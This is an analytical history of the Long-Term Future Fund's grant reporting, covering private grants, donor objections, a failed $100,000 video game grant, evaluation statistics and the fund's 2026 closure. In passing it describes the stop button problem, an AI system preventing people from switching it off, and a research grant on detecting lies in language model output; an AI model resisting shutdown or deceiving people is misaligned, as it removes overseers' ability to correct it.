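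By November the fund's income was steadier, and Parikh (2023) could focus on projects just below the funding bar in *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants*. He later retitled the post *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected*. It describes ten composite grants, each combining details from one to three real applications, which would have cost $467,000 in total. Nine concern AI, and the tenth is a study of how Australia could withstand a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

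One composite applicant wants $50,000 for nine months of independent research on what knowledge language models contain and how to detect lies in their output. The applicant has written two workshop papers, one of which placed in the top three in a competition at a leading machine-learning conference. An earlier, smaller grant from the fund went fairly well, but its results were not among the top 5% from the previous year's grantees.

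Open Philanthropy was still matching donations two to one, so about $16,700 from a donor would have paid for the whole project. Parikh advised readers to consider giving more if they thought the ten projects were better than their next best option, and less if they thought them worse.

But the description includes little of the managers' reasoning. Parikh did not mention Larsen's doubt, from the previous report, about whether such detectors survive training, and the sentence about the applicant's plans is unfinished. Donors also cannot learn from a composite whom the fund paid or what came of the work. A composite may combine one applicant's record with another's proposal, and donors would then be judging a combination that no manager scored.

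Parikh chose some of the most promising recent rejections, and did not mention drawing them at random as he and Zhang had done in August. His selection could have made additional donations look more valuable than they were. A reply in the comments describes grants just above the bar as much like these, which eases that concern somewhat. When the bar fell again, Zhang told readers of the 2024 report to treat Parikh's examples as grants the fund would now narrowly accept.

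Parikh worried that the list might discourage good applicants, but decided that transparency was better. He was also seriously considering investigating what established organisations would do with extra money, to find out whether the fund should keep specialising in small projects.

The Long-Term Future Fund repeated the exercise on 29 November 2024 in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, with nine fictionalised cases from the previous six months. They range from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research. This time the cases included both narrow acceptances and narrow rejections, and a reader complained that the post did not identify which were which. The verdicts would matter little to donors if all nine cases were equally close to the bar, but the post also leaves out any doubts about the applicants.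 It describes their achievements at length, as the applicants might have done themselves. It therefore gives less insight into the managers' judgment than Parikh's remark about the top 5%.

### Reporting after March 2024

The 2024 payout report appears to have been the fund's last. In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* referred donors to the "2024 and 2022-2023 payout reports". Around the same time Zhang linked to the report ending in March 2024 in an update on Manifund, a funding site where the LTFF had also raised money. He wrote that there was "unfortunately nothing more recent", but that he hoped to change that soon. The announcement of the fund's closure in August 2026, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, mentions no later report. For grants made in the fund's last two years, donors had the one-line entries in the database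 and the nine fictionalised cases.

EA Funds announced a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on the same day. Its new full-time team, which Parikh advises, promised to keep using the database and to publish quarterly reports with "representative write-ups" of what it funded and why. The totals in those reports would include grants that had to stay private. The team expected to publish the first report before the end of 2026.

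## Donors' objections and the $100,000 video game grant

### The thread on optional reports

Donors had been asking for better reporting for almost five years. In December 2021, commenting on abergal and Jonas_'s announcement that grantees could decline a public report, forum user Devon Fritz suggested that the funds disclose the type of each private grant and withhold only the recipient's name. For example, a fund could state in one line that $100,000 went to individuals' mental health support in the last quarter. Fritz was very sceptical that such grants were the best way to improve the long-term future, and would be less likely to support a fund that made them. Other donors might feel the opposite, but neither group could act on its view without knowing that the grants existed.

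Bergal liked the idea and promised to discuss it. She guessed that most grantees would agree to it, but she wanted them to be free to opt out of even very broad categories. The fund later did part of what Fritz asked by listing many grants without names in both of its revived payout reports. For the grants they omit, the reports give only the number of grants and the total amount. Totals by type would have revealed little about individual grantees, at least where several grants shared a category.

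In April 2022 another user, jayquigley, asked for news and worried that donations might disappear into "mysterious black holes". Parikh replied two days later, introducing himself as interim project lead. He wrote that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that donors' money did not go to projects they could learn little or nothing about. He thought EA Funds was mostly for donors who were "happy to lean on the judgment of our fund managers", and that people who did not trust that judgment could probably find a better place to give. He also admitted that EA Funds tried hard to serve grantees and might serve donors less well as a result.

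Robert Jones objected in August 2022 that EA Funds was not advertising itself to such a narrow group. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, recommended on its website that "most people" donate through a reputable fund, and the first four funds on its list belonged to EA Funds. Jones said that most people cannot form a view of individual fund managers. He added that each fund's page listed reasons not to donate, but that these did not include the possibility that the fund might not account for its spending. Zhang agreed that there seemed to be a "communication mismatch". In April 2024 another user noted that Giving What We Can still presented the funds the same way.

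Giving What We Can had already evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations on global catastrophic risks, according to the organisation's *Effective Altruism Funds*. This partly answers Jones, because a donor who can't assess a fund manager can still trust an organisation that has tried to, but it doesn't address his complaint about the missing warning.

### Who paid for the private grants

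After FTX collapsed in November 2022, an anonymous user asked whether the funds had reconsidered, and why they did not let people donate only to publicly reported projects. Someone who appears to be Parikh replied that the vast majority of projects did not opt out of public reporting and that trustees oversaw large grants. He added that the restriction would probably make no difference, because the fund could use other donors' money for the private grants.

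His arithmetic was right. Unreported grants made up at most about 12% of the money between January 2022 and April 2023, so donors would have had to restrict at least 88% of it before the fund had to cut any private grants. But the argument only makes sense if the fund was paying for private grants itself, and in April Parikh had told donors that private funders paid for them.

The fund's own figures are also evidence against his April answer. Bergal and colleagues counted only two grants that the fund referred elsewhere, worth $501,000 together. Even if both were private, about 50 of that period's 52 unreported grants would be left unexplained. The fund's total of grants paid in the following period also seems to include the unreported ones. The simplest reading is that the fund paid for most of the unreported grants with its own money, though it may have passed some to private donors in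 a way that neither report counted.

The original policy had promised only that managers might ask to forward applications they were uneasy about. In the same thread, a fund manager said that if a private grant to an organisation exceeded £25,000, the fund typically referred it elsewhere, because the parent charity would have to name the organisation in its annual accounts. Two large referrals fit that practice well. Parikh seems to have described something the fund did occasionally as if it were the rule, and a donor who relied on his answer would have been misled about where some of the money went.

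A donor to EA Funds' global health fund, more modest in this demand than most, wrote that the managers did not need to publish their full reasoning but did need to account for money they held on trust. Charity law requires only some of this accounting. As other commenters explained, British and American charities have to disclose larger grants to organisations but not grants to individuals, and much of the LTFF's work consisted of grants to individuals.

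One donor who criticized private grants also complained that three of the four funds had published no report for roughly a year. The donor later withdrew that complaint as misleading, because the database, which promptly listed recipients and amounts, had replaced the reports, and wrote, "I support this change and regret the error." The donor did not withdraw the objection to secret grants, and added that EA Funds might use them to support other projects inside its own parent charity without outsiders noticing.

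As a compromise, another commenter proposed that EA Funds limit the size of private grants and their share of spending, and set stricter conflict-of-interest rules for them. For larger private grants, a jury of randomly chosen donors would sign confidentiality agreements, read roughly what the fund would otherwise have published, and vote on whether the grant and the secrecy were reasonable. Everyone else would see the vote totals. Others worried that jurors who did not learn the recipient's name could not spot someone with a record of bad behaviour. The workload would have been manageable, since the LTFF made only about three unreported grants a month in 2022 and early 2023.

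### The game that nobody could find

The next big dispute concerned a grant that the fund had disclosed. On 3 June 2024, nine days before the fund published its second revived payout report, Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, described looking through the database out of curiosity about what had come of the projects. One entry, from July 2022, recorded $100,000 to Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

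Nearly two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game outside EA Funds' website. The company had released one game, the city-building simulator NewCity, in 2020 and had since abandoned it. Nicolae also doubted that the new game would have been worth $100,000 even if it had appeared, because Robert Miles had explained the problem clearly in two videos in 2017. Nicolae estimated that the same money could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children.

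The database had worked as Parikh hoped. A stranger could use the recipient's name and the grant's purpose, amount and date to check on a grant and hold the fund to account. But Nicolae could only guess that NewCity had been the main evidence of the company's ability, because the fund had never explained the grant. Nobody could have run the same check on the dozens of entries that didn't name a recipient.

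The primary evaluator replied in the comments on *Review of Past Grants*. He was evidently Habryka, since he mentioned his years at Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs. He conceded that the creator did not seem to have done much with the money, which made the grant bad in retrospect, and that he probably would not make it today. He had approved it at the peak of a period when money was abundant, partly because of FTX, and good projects were very hard to find. He still thought games were a promising way to explain AI safety ideas. He argued that most early-stage projects produce nothing and that $100,000 buys only about two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates.

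Zhang was sceptical of the whole genre. He pointed to a game about an AI that makes paperclips, which conveyed the main ideas faithfully and had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but he knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. Habryka answered that he knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. The two managers' disagreement suggests that Lone Pine's game would have been hard to judge even if the company had finished it.

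The general defence, that a fund looking for rare successes must accept many failures, answers only part of Nicolae's complaint. One commenter distinguished the risk that a game influences nobody from the risk that it is never made. Nobody can reliably predict which videos or games will become popular, but it should be much easier to predict whether a paid developer will produce one, and repeated failures to deliver would suggest that the fund was vetting people badly. Another critic worried that if managers expect most grants to fail, they can never call any particular grant a mistake, and so can't learn from it.

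Nicolae had also written that donors expected analysis comparable to that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detailed research on global health programmes. Habryka begged readers not to expect this from anyone working on the long-term future, and told those who wanted it, "Do not give to the LTFF." Zhang noted that the fund's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million, so the fund could not put nearly as much work into each grant. He also asked how the fund could make its speculative nature clearer. One suggestion was to rename it the Moonshot Fund.

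### Monitoring and recovering a grant

A reader asked what conditions the fund had attached to the grant and whether it could get the money back. Parikh appears to have written the answer, since its writer dealt personally with grantees who wanted to change or return their grants, and Zhang mentioned that "Caleb" had already commented. Every grantee signed an agreement stating the grant's purpose, the records to keep, the prohibited uses and when the fund could recover the money. Grantees also submitted a progress report every six months, which the fund used when they applied again.

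The fund had paid Lone Pine without tying instalments to results. Parikh thought tying them might have been better, and would probably try it with a similar grant now. But agreeing on concrete criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application, and he was unsure that this was worth the extra time. It probably was for a $100,000 grant to a company with one earlier product. A first instalment to pay for a playable prototype would have limited the loss, and the criterion would have been easy to write.

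Grant agreements often allowed the fund to reclaim money for unsatisfactory progress. Parikh was nervous about doing so unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand, and much more comfortable reclaiming money that a grantee had spent on something else. As a compromise, a commenter proposed that a grantee who delivered nothing should have to show an honest effort, in this case perhaps about five or six months of full-time work. That was close to the upper end of Habryka's estimate of what the money could buy. Parikh believed, without saying why, that the grantee had put in the hours, and said he would be much more inclined to reclaim the money if he learned otherwise.

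If Lone Pine reported on schedule, the fund would have known about its progress well before Nicolae searched for it. The fund collected this information for its own later decisions and published none of it. With a one-word status in the database, such as "completed" or "abandoned", donors could have learned most of what Nicolae had to search for.

### Counting successes as well as failures

Nicolae claimed to have found "numerous other cases, many even worse", but named none. Parikh asked for the list so that he could compare it with the fund's progress reports. Without the list, readers had one failed grant, which accounted for 0.8% of the money the fund paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. Readers can't tell from one failure how often a fund succeeds, particularly when a critic has gone looking for that failure.

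A fund that relies on rare successes still needs to know how often they occur. If each success is worth 20 times the cost of a grant and each failure is worth nothing, a fund with a 10% success rate produces twice the value of what it spends, while a fund with a 3% success rate produces only 60% of what it spends. Someone who read about only a few failures or only a few successes from each fund could not tell which was which.

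Sempere (2021), an outside researcher, had already evaluated grants from two rounds, held in November 2018 and April 2019, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Ozzie Gooen, one of the guest managers of May 2021, had suggested the work. Sempere searched the web and two forums for each grantee and judged whether the project had achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something of similar value. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23 as follows.

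| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but by his own figures, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Those 11 received 41% of the money. If all six unclear grants had also done well, the share of grants would rise to 74%. The uncertainty is large because the unclear grants received more than a third of the money. Sempere followed up on some grantees with little online presence and found they had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. Nicolae's search could have missed work in the same way, although the evaluator's concession makes this unlikely for Lone Pine.

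Sempere's count does not measure how much good the grants did. A reader pointed out that 99% of the value might have come from a single grant, even one that Sempere had classed as a disappointment. The results also date from when the fund was smaller and had a largely different team. Sempere could compare projects with the managers' stated reasons because the fund still published those reasons. Someone repeating the exercise for most grants after 2021 would have only a one-line statement of purpose to compare with the result.

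He shared his assessments of individual grantees with some of the fund's managers but published only two of them, because he feared that public criticism would hurt people who had taken reasonable risks. The fund could have published totals like those in the table every year without exposing individual grantees to such criticism.

In the 2024 discussion, Gooen thought it reasonable for the LTFF to spend 2 to 8% of its budget on evaluation, but warned that funders seldom want to pay for it. Another commenter suggested giving 2% of the grant money to an outside evaluator. Assuming a budget of $1 million a year, the commenter calculated that this would provide $60,000 over three years, enough for a competent person to work on the review for four to six months. The fund was much larger than that, having paid out about $17.5 million in the 27 months to March 2024. Two percent of that is about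 $350,000, or roughly $750 for each of the 468 grants, which would have paid for two to three years of work at the commenter's rates.

Parikh agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations. He wrote that it had commissioned some such work and been unhappy with the results. He thought finding a better approach should probably be a priority for the second half of 2024, and he wanted to look separately at areas such as technical AI safety, governance, biosecurity and communications. Habryka said that better public retrospectives would be among his top priorities if he had more time.

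Parikh later spent no more than 20 minutes checking what about 18 recipients of early-career LTFF grants were doing, according to *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments. At least 14 were doing work he considered clearly relevant to the fund's aims, and he could not quickly find out what the other four were doing. He treated the result as moderate evidence for himself and weak evidence for others. A reader replied that successful applicants were already the most persistent and accomplished ones. Parikh would also have needed to look up applicants the fund had narrowly rejected, whose names it had, to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the people.

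### The fund's closure

Parikh announced the end of the LTFF on 11 August 2026. Its successor launched the same day, according to the forum's page on the *Transformative AI Fund*. EA Funds had earlier planned to keep the LTFF going. In *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, EA Funds said it was hiring full-time leaders for the LTFF and expected them to rename it, and acknowledged that it had communicated too little.

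In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote, speaking for himself, that few others had been making grants in AI safety when the LTFF started in 2017, but that several large programmes now did. He and his colleagues also thought their other work would achieve more. He accepted that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff, but doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop the deep knowledge needed to recognise neglected ideas. The LTFF had tried to get that knowledge by relying on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded.

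His last reason concerned the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which now housed EA Funds. Many of the grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, also created the most legal risk for CEA. Others threatened its reputation. Over time he found himself considering only grants that CEA could comfortably handle. He thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA, but did not want to make it himself.

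The fund had about $3.7 million left. About $2.8 million would go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform Habryka had started for several funders to allocate money together. The remaining $0.9 million or so would help the Transformative AI Fund make its first grants. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees, normally 5%, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that fees were the smaller problem, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

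Parikh said he did not want to hand the LTFF's name to a new team because its track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". New managers would inherit a reputation, good or bad, that they had not earned. In 2022 he had likewise advised donors to give only if they trusted the managers. His reasoning also strengthens the case for signed explanations, since donors relying on particular people's judgment need to know who decided what. Giving What We Can agreed that the record belonged to the old team and declined to extend its 2023 evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund.
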